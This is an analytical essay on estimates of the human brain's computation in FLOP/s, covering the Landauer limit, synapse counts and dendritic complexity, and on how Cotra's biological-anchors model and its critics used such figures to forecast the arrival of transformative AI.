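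The calculation is more useful for testing how high the figure could go. The two unknown factors together would have to multiply the result by at least 100,000 to bring it above 10^17 FLOP/s. This could happen if, for example, the network matched people at what it does but did less than a hundred-thousandth of the visual cortex's work. That is possible, but the factor seems large for a network that can name the objects in most photographs. Carlsmith therefore treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range "isn't much too low". The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019, using networks for images, speech and translation, and took them to suggest that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's functional capacity.

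### Dividing the brain's power by Landauer's limit

Physics offers a ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is:

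1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it spent all of that on erasing bits as cheaply as physics allows, it could erase:

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

In 2016 Sandberg published a higher ceiling, 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second, also from 20 watts at body temperature. His ceiling is higher because he used a lower energy per bit, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The formula gives that value if we use the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, so the difference looks like a mistake in the logarithm rather than a disagreement about physics. For a ceiling this high, a factor of 2.3 matters little.

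Both figures count erased bits rather than FLOP. We can treat 7 × 10^21 as a ceiling on the required FLOP/s only if a computer never needs more than one FLOP to reproduce what the brain does each time it erases a bit. This ceiling may be higher than necessary. Sharma (2026) points out in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that a single FLOP corresponds to many operations on individual bits, so one FLOP might do the work of many erasures. If it did the work of a thousand, the ceiling would drop to 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

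The assumption may be too strict in another respect. Some computation is physically possible without erasing information, and the brain may use physical processes that take a cell almost no energy but would take a computer many FLOP to imitate. For reasons like these, Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive. He still thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more FLOP/s than the ceiling, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that they don't.

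The brain probably handles far fewer bits than its energy supply would physically allow. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the physical minimum of energy for each bit they handle. If that were true of the whole brain, it would handle roughly 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits a second. This is close to the range obtained by counting synapses, though we would still have to convert bits into FLOP to compare the two.

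### Counting messages

The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit used to rate computers on work that consists mostly of fetching data. A test program moves through a huge network, and the score is the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and estimated the brain's total at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

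It then looked at a few computers with scores for both TEPS and FLOP/s. These performed at about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or one link followed for about every 590 FLOP. If the brain had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith includes the estimate mostly to encourage further work, and says he has not vetted it.

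The TEPS estimate uses the same kinds of inputs as the synapse estimate, so it isn't independent support for a figure around 10^16 or 10^17. AI Impacts puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 and the average rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying the two low values, then the two high ones, gives exactly the TEPS range above. The method therefore repeats the synapse multiplication, with 590 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The 590 comes from how engineers balance their machines, and it is hard to see why a brain would have the same ratio.

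### Why agreement among synapse counts is weak confirmation

Many people have estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying its number of synapses by the rate at which neurons spike. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, including those of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the physicist Max Tegmark, Bostrom and Kurzweil.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or calculations per second at each | Result per second |
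|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synapse operations |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits, which he converted to about 10^12 FLOP |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | About 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per spike |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP |

The results run from 10^12 to 10^17, and most of the variation comes from different figures for the number of synapses and how often spikes arrive, shown in the first two columns of numbers. All the estimates assume that spikes arriving at synapses are the right thing to count, and that each is worth about one simple operation. If that assumption is wrong, none of the estimates is a good guide. Another estimate of the same kind may improve the figures for synapses and spikes, but it wouldn't test whether spikes at synapses measure what the brain computes.

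Estimates that don't start from synapses are better evidence. Moravec's retina calculation and the visual-cortex calculation both start from what working programs need, so a mistake about synapses would not affect them. Both are compatible with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, but they support it only modestly because they are so uncertain that they would be compatible with many other figures too.

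He didn't try to get a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect lower requirements. He also has the impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity on every question. Someone who thinks a synapse is simple will probably think the same about dendrites and learning, so their judgments on these questions aren't fully independent evidence.

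### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Sharma estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation could power with the energy it has, measured in human brains. He takes a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second for the brain from earlier reviews, including Sandberg and Bostrom's, and adopts the middle value, 10^16 FLOP/s, as a rough yardstick. He estimates that if humanity put its whole energy supply into AI computing at present efficiencies, it would get about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or the equivalent of two billion brains. Carlsmith's range for the brain would instead give between 200 million and two trillion.

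The choice of estimate for the brain's computation also affects Sharma's claim that the brain does more computation per joule than chips do. His figures for the brain's efficiency, 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, are the older estimates divided by 20 watts. He assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in real use, which makes the brain at least 50 times as efficient. But if 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, is enough to match a brain, the brain's efficiency falls to 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, half that of the chips.

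Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, derive a new estimate of the brain's computing capacity. They simulate small groups of neurons whose cell bodies are spread over the surface of a sphere, which they find is the arrangement that uses the least energy for symmetrically connected groups. Some of these "neural spheres" repeat a pattern of spikes that lasts more than a tenth of a second, and others fire irregularly. Ma and Guo suggest that the brain stores memories in the repeating spheres and processes information with the irregular ones. They predict that a brain organised this way would perform 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which they describe as a thousand times the original estimates.

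The calculation starts from patterns in groups of neurons, so it is a more independent check on the synapse counts than another synapse count would be. But the evidence for it is thin. The paper's most exhaustive simulation has only five neurons, run from 221,551 starting conditions, and the paper calls the architecture "a possible working mode of the brain". Three significant figures also imply too much precision for a quantity that other researchers can't estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

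Ma and Guo support the figure by calculating that it would make the brain 79% efficient by Landauer's principle. This shows that physics allows the figure, but physics allows every lower figure too. The percentage also depends heavily on how many bits a FLOP erases. For 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s to account for 79% of 20 watts at Landauer's minimum, each FLOP would have to erase about 850 bits. If each erased one bit, the efficiency would be about 0.1%. An efficiency of 79% is very hard to reconcile with Laughlin and colleagues' estimate that cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum.

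*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead estimates how many AI systems people might come to regard as minds. Shiller defines these systems by traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, so a system can qualify regardless of its FLOP/s. One of his two approaches adds up the roles such systems might fill, and the other projects the supply of AI chips. He notes that earlier attempts counted basic operations, which avoids deciding where one digital individual ends and another begins but requires some idea of what a given number of operations means.

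Of the three, only Ma and Guo give a new reason to change the estimate of the brain's capacity, and the reason is too weak to justify a large change.

### How sure the estimate is

Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities express his personal confidence. He says that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscience has no consensus on the question.

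Together the two statements leave a lot of room for doubt. "More likely than not" could leave nearly half of the probability on budgets above 10^15, most of it spread over the millionfold range up to 10^21. The $999 graphics card of January 2024 reaches about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, the precision that he guesses is sufficient. Three of these cards would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but 10^21 would take 2.5 million of them, costing about $2.5 billion. If speed per dollar doubled every year, needing a million times more computation would delay any date based on price by twenty years. At the much slower rate at which consumer cards have lately improved, the delay would be longer.

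More data might not settle the matter soon, because experts disagree about which assumption to start from. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want strong evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want strong evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith notes that if we assume the brain is very complex until proven otherwise, nobody is likely to be able to prove otherwise with present knowledge. Several experts told him that views on this, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition people trained in.

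He answers that "we can't rule out X" is a poor reason to make X the best guess. That is reasonable for someone who needs an estimate now, as Open Philanthropy did. But it makes 10^15 a judgment about which simplifications are harmless, and one good discovery about neurons could raise or lower it.

The budget also leaves out training. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go made by the AI company DeepMind, trained by playing about five million games against itself.

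## Whether training costs scaled from biology can date machine intelligence

AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of weaker games of Go before it could play a strong one, so training it took millions of times as much computation as playing a single game. Estimates that date machine intelligence only by the computation needed to run a program leave out the computation needed to train it.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought the forecasts of the 1990s had made this mistake. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she says they tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She considered this too early because the forecasts left out the computation needed to find a program that makes the computer behave like a brain. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that computation, and Open Philanthropy had wanted Carlsmith's number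 for this study.

### The machine Cotra wanted to date

Cotra forecasts "transformative AI", which she defines as AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold, so that the economy would double in two and a half years instead of twenty-five. To make the date calculable, she imagines a single trained model, copied as often as necessary, that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. She treats the year when someone could afford to train that model as the year when transformative AI arrives. She grants that a collection of specialised programs might have the same effect sooner, and that a shortage of training data might delay it.

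To estimate the size of the model, Cotra starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and makes two adjustments. The model could have gaps in ability that a person doesn't have, which might reduce the compute it needs by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, so she adds a couple of orders of magnitude. Eyes, for example, resolve more detail than cameras, take up less space and need less energy to make. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to manufacture, so the result depends on what you compare. Together, the two adjustments give a model that needs ten times the brain's running compute, or 10^16 FLOP/s.

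### Six estimates of the training compute

The computation needed to train such a model is much less certain. Cotra used six biological anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives these values in *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), its guide to her report.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
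| Lifetime | A machine learns about as efficiently as a growing child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers, called parameters, as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
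| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up, to the age of 32, as the training run. For a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s that comes to about 10^24 FLOP, but the median in Cotra's model is ten thousand times higher. Part of the increase reflects the inefficiency of human designs. She also noticed that a low figure would have given projects the size of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the video game StarCraft II, a good chance of producing transformative AI, and they plainly hadn't. (Google's language model PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, had passed the unadjusted figure by 2022.)

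For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Spreading the total of 10^41 FLOP over 10^21 animals and about 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) gives each animal 5,000 FLOP/s. That is about right for a worm with a few thousand synapses, if each synapse receives one spike a second and a spike counts as one FLOP.

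The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They use the brain only to set the size of the model, and take the amount of training from experience with artificial networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. The effective horizon is the amount of experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change improved it. This may be one sentence for a program that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, and could be months for one that learns to run a business. The number of data points grows with the size of the model, and a comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her median as 22 trillion.

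On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the short range is about 30 seconds, so the requirement is roughly:

10^16 × 30 × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

The medium and long horizon ranges require a thousand and a million times as much training compute as the short range, because the requirement is proportional to the horizon. Epoch AI's medians are about 1.5 to 15 times as high as these products but follow the same pattern. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

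Under the genome anchor, the model has far fewer parameters, under a billion. But its training would resemble evolution, where success takes a long time to judge, so each data point would last for years. Overall, Cotra's estimate of the training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra turned the requirement into dates by projecting three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

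A simplified calculation shows how the trends combine. Cotra reckoned that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Suppose that algorithms halve the requirement every three years, and that spending has reached its ceiling, which is $300 billion for an economy of $30 trillion. In 2047, 27 years after the starting point:

10^17 × 2^(27 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar

3 × 10^11 dollars × 1.8 × 10^20 ≈ 5 × 10^31 FLOP

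5 × 10^31 × 2^(27 ÷ 3) ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP, counted as if algorithms had stayed as they were in 2020

This is the median requirement for medium-horizon training. Anchors with lower requirements carry 30% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor carries another 30%, so the forecast reaches 50% close to the date when somebody can afford medium-horizon training. Cotra's full model has a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It gives transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She thought the model overestimated the chance of arrival by early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

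In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since that would soon produce systems capable of the rest. Much of that work is writing code, which a model might learn with short horizons. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Her main reasons for the ten-year shift didn't include a new estimate of the brain's capacity, which remained at 10^15 FLOP/s.

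### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988. In *Mind Children*, published that year, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed years early, with Japan's Earth Simulator running at about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

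Yudkowsky says the date depends on three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec could read the first off a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about the third. A forecaster who doesn't know one of these factors can't date machine intelligence, however well they know the other two.

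Yudkowsky denies that the brain's FLOP/s can supply the missing factor, because brains and machines use computation so differently. He draws an analogy with electric power, arguing that nobody would conclude that AI was due as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

He gives several reasons for expecting a large mismatch. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must recognise things at a glance in no more than about a hundred sequential steps, with huge numbers of cells working in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence. A fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't always true, so a chip can do some jobs with little computation that would take a brain an enormous amount. Synapses are also noisy, unlike transistors. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times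 the physical minimum of energy. If evolution left that much waste in neurons, which are very old, he doubts that it found efficient software for general intelligence, which is recent.

He is therefore confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind that runs on less compute than a brain uses. People who understand it poorly may need vastly more. We can't infer from the brain's compute where in that range the engineers of 2030 or 2050 will be.

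In Yudkowsky's view, adding training compute repeats the error with larger numbers. Cotra's calculation describes one route, training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020, made steadily more efficient. Yudkowsky expects that if AI takes until 2040, it will come from methods that nobody knows yet and that use computing power differently. A halving time for algorithms can't represent that change, because it only describes the old route becoming more efficient.

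Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's estimate of 2050 fits it exactly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), objected that the earlier forecasts had been too early, which doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument that Cotra's was too late. Alexander also reports that Yudkowsky, with some embarrassment, named his own anchor for training compute, somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. By Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

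### A bound on the date

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are mainly useful for bounding the date of AI's arrival, and that Yudkowsky had treated them as an attempt to pinpoint it. Karnofsky had already explained the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021). It estimates what it would cost to train a brain-sized model to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for somebody to try. The estimate is useful even if AI arrives another way. If brute-force training would work, AI should arrive by the time people can afford it, and a cleverer method can only bring the date forward. The argument doesn't require brains and machines to use computation in the same way.

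This is a good reply to most of what Yudkowsky says about waste in the brain, because a wasteful brain makes the bound looser without making it wrong. In his essay, a character named OpenPhil makes a version of this argument, calling the estimate a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky's own character admits that "there's some justice to that". Yudkowsky still maintains that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very little evidence about when AI will arrive. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he had reached that view without the anchors.

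The bound depends on brute force working. Cotra put the chance at 80% that it would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. The evolution anchor looks like a safer ceiling because evolution did produce human intelligence, but its 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals evolved in a world, which a project repeating the process would also need to simulate. Cotra accepts that this simulation would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game.

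### Birds, aircraft and childhoods

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defended the brain as an anchor in 2021 by comparing it with birds. Birds are intricate and efficient, and in 1900 nobody fully understood how they flew. That would have been a poor reason to think artificial flight was a long way off, because engineers needed only wings, a way to steer and an engine with enough power for its weight. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a crude one would work. Kokotajlo concluded that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be difficult, and that the computation in a human lifetime is a reasonable milestone.

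He is right about complexity, but the comparison with flight gives less support for a date. Power-to-weight ratios can be compared between birds and aircraft because both have to stay up in the same air, but Yudkowsky objects that FLOPs cannot be compared that way between brains and chips. Engine power did not settle the date of flight either. Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine of about 50 horsepower when it fell into the Potomac River in December 1903, and nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower.

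Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, argued the same year that the lifetime anchor deserved more than the 5% weight Cotra gave it. He assumes that researchers will eventually work out the brain's learning algorithms and build machines that use them. Such a machine should need roughly the computation of one childhood, plus whatever the researchers use for trial runs. Cotra counted AlphaStar as evidence against a low requirement, but AlphaStar didn't learn the way a brain does, so on Byrnes's assumption its failure to become generally intelligent is weak evidence. His argument makes early dates more plausible but doesn't supply one. If a childhood's worth of computation is enough, the date depends on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which can't be predicted from trends in computing.

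### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) calls Cotra's report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s and asks why its predicted date now looks about twenty years too late. The forecasters Alexander follows give estimates ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He relies on a 2025 report card in which John Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020.

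The important quantity is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

| | Expected growth a year | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|
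| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra was nearly right about spending and prices. Training computation grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because companies ran training for longer, which neither model had included. But algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The trends Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 combine to growth of only about 2.5 times a year, so her forecast would have fallen behind even faster in those years.

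Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image-recognition programs. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less training compute to match the performance of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but cannot aim directly at transformative AI until somebody has built it.

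Alexander thinks that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the gains already made, and that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, but it wasn't the main problem, because even a halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, far below 3.0. Some readers had doubted this input early. In 2022 a commenter on Cotra's update asked whether efficiency was really doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reworked her inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period.

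When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this to mean that one bad estimate spoiled a forecast that was otherwise nearly correct. The evidence doesn't establish this, because although growth rates from 2020 to 2025 are on record, nobody can check how much effective compute transformative AI requires until somebody builds it. Alexander thinks 2030 is about right because it agrees with what forecasters currently believe.

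He also writes that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and they still aren't transformative. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's effective horizon, which is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. A system trained on short stretches of text may learn to do tasks that take people hours, which would support the short-horizon anchor. To rule the anchor out, somebody would have to train a model this way with the equivalent of about 10^32 FLOP at 2020 efficiency and get nothing transformative, and nobody has used that much compute.

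### How much a wide distribution tells us

Cotra and Yudkowsky agree that the amount of computation required for training is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but they disagree about whether a probability distribution over that range is useful.

There is a simple argument that training costs scaled from biology can help date machine intelligence. Suppose that the compute required is equally likely to fall in any of 22 orders of magnitude, and that we know nothing else about it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each year has about a 4.5% chance of being the one in which it reaches the requirement. The risk of an early arrival then depends on how fast compute is growing and hardly at all on the details of the brain. This sort of answer was enough for Open Philanthropy. Cotra says that the most important question for its grants was whether transformative AI had a chance in the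 tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. She also felt that people's opinions had split artificially into "any day now" and "maybe 70 years". The biological anchors showed how training could take much more compute than running one brain without putting AI many decades away.

An admiring review posted under Cotra's draft compares the framework to a climate model and says it assumes almost nothing. A reader who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the requirement, change how fast it falls, and still use the model. But if the framework accepts any belief, its dates come from the beliefs its users put in, and informed people held very different ones. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* records that Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020. By that November, two months after Cotra posted her draft, he gave even odds that what he called the point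 of no return would come by 2030.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this gave better results for the same computation, which ought to bring transformative AI closer. Cotra, however, had fixed the size of her model by reference to the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size needs. The study implied that it needs more, so she counted the finding as a reason to expect a higher computing requirement. Commenters on her update objected that a more efficient way to train can't make AI harder to reach, since developers could keep using the old one. Her reading makes sense if a machine has to be about as big as a brain, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects.

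The distribution also reflected less uncertainty than its 22 orders of magnitude suggest. Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra had entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values, without uncertainty ranges. The effect of an error in a halving time grows every year, so a model can include a very wide range of training requirements and still produce too narrow a range of dates. Alexander estimated that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones he and others now consider most likely. The anchors showed that it was reasonable to expect transformative AI within decades, but they could not support a median of 2050 over one of 2035, because that choice depended on growth rates unrelated to biology.

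### Task length in place of the brain

Some forecasters still use effective compute, but they estimate how much is needed from measurements of what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. The organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, called its time horizon. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute that an "automated coder" would require. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements from METR. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again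 in its next update, in August 2026.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has a simpler version of the calculation. If the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every 170 days, it reaches one month in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, or a factor of nearly 400. A working month is about 167 hours, so the calculation must start from tasks of about 26 minutes.

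This method needs no conversion from neurons to FLOP, but the forecaster still has to decide what task length is long enough. Redwood Research chose a month because AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially, but had little confidence in extending the trend for four years. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project guessed that the equivalent point was between a few weeks and a few months. The forecast therefore still depends on Yudkowsky's unknown factor, now measured in task length instead of FLOP.

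A wrong guess about the threshold shifts the forecast date less when the threshold is measured by the length of a task, at least while the trend holds. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a year requires 3.6 more doublings, or about 20 months at 170 days each. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, going from medium-horizon to long-horizon training would delay the date by more than eleven years.

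## The view that the usual counts miss much of what neurons do

Cotra based the size of her hypothetical model on Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is based on the assumption that a neuron does little more than add up its inputs and fire when the total is high enough. Many neuroscientists think this leaves out most of what the cell does, because dendrites also process the signals they receive. If they are right, the usual counts could be too low by several orders of magnitude.

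### A deep network to imitate one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much a neuron does by training an artificial neural network to imitate it. The neuron was a detailed simulation of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into small compartments and tracks a dozen types of ion channel in each. The researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded when the cell fired. The artificial network received the same input and was trained to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond.

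They first tried the method on the standard simplified neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit could copy it. Copying the rat cell took seven layers of 128 units each. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version, gives a range of five to eight layers. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, the seven-layer network gave the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1% of the time.

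Most of this depth came from NMDA receptors, one type of protein that receives chemical signals at synapses. These receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it equally well.

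A note from the researchers' institute, ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 of the simple units in artificial networks. In a forum post, St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded that earlier comparisons had probably underestimated animal brains. The result looks dramatic in FLOP/s. The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters, and each needs a multiplication and an addition every millisecond:

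10^7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron

2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain

That is two million times the usual estimate, and above the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought was very probably enough. It is somewhat too high, because less than a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex and most of the others are small cells with few inputs. But even divided by five, it would still be hundreds of thousands of times the usual estimate.

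### Spikes inside human dendrites

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues studied living brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its dendrite, and found that the dendrite produced its own spikes, carried by calcium. These calcium spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as it grew stronger, whereas an ordinary spike is the same size however strong the input.

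To see what a neuron could do with such spikes, the researchers built a computer model with two groups of 25 synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. Either group alone set off a full dendritic spike, but both together produced only a weak one. The modeled dendrite therefore computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A unit that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, because two active inputs give a larger total than one active input. Artificial networks need an extra layer to compute XOR.

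The recordings support the first part of this claim better than the second. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire. The clearest sign of an effect on output came from four cells that fired less as the current into the dendrite increased. According to ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who led the work, also cautioned that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, so human neurons may not be unusual.

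XOR takes little computation, since three simple units can compute it. If every neuron had a hundred branches like this, and each branch took ten FLOP every millisecond, the whole brain would perform 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. The discovery is strong evidence against the view that a neuron only adds up its inputs, but by itself it doesn't justify a figure like 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Comparisons of human and rat neurons

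Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2025), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, used the imitation method to score the complexity of individual neurons. They trained the same three-layer network to imitate each of 24 simulated neurons, half human and half rat, and gave a neuron a higher score the worse the network imitated it. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22. The total area of a cell's dendrites was the best single predictor of its score. The final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, presents it as evidence that human abilities may come from the complexity of single cells as well as from their number.

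The scores sound further apart than the underlying results. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the researchers share their trained networks, gives the formula:

score = log10(1000 × (1 − A)) ÷ log10(100)

Here A is the accuracy measure that was 99.1% for the seven-layer network. A score of 0.38 corresponds to an A of about 99.4%, and 0.22 to about 99.7%. The three-layer network therefore made about twice as many errors on human cells, but it imitated both kinds of cell well. Nobody has a way to convert the score into FLOP/s.

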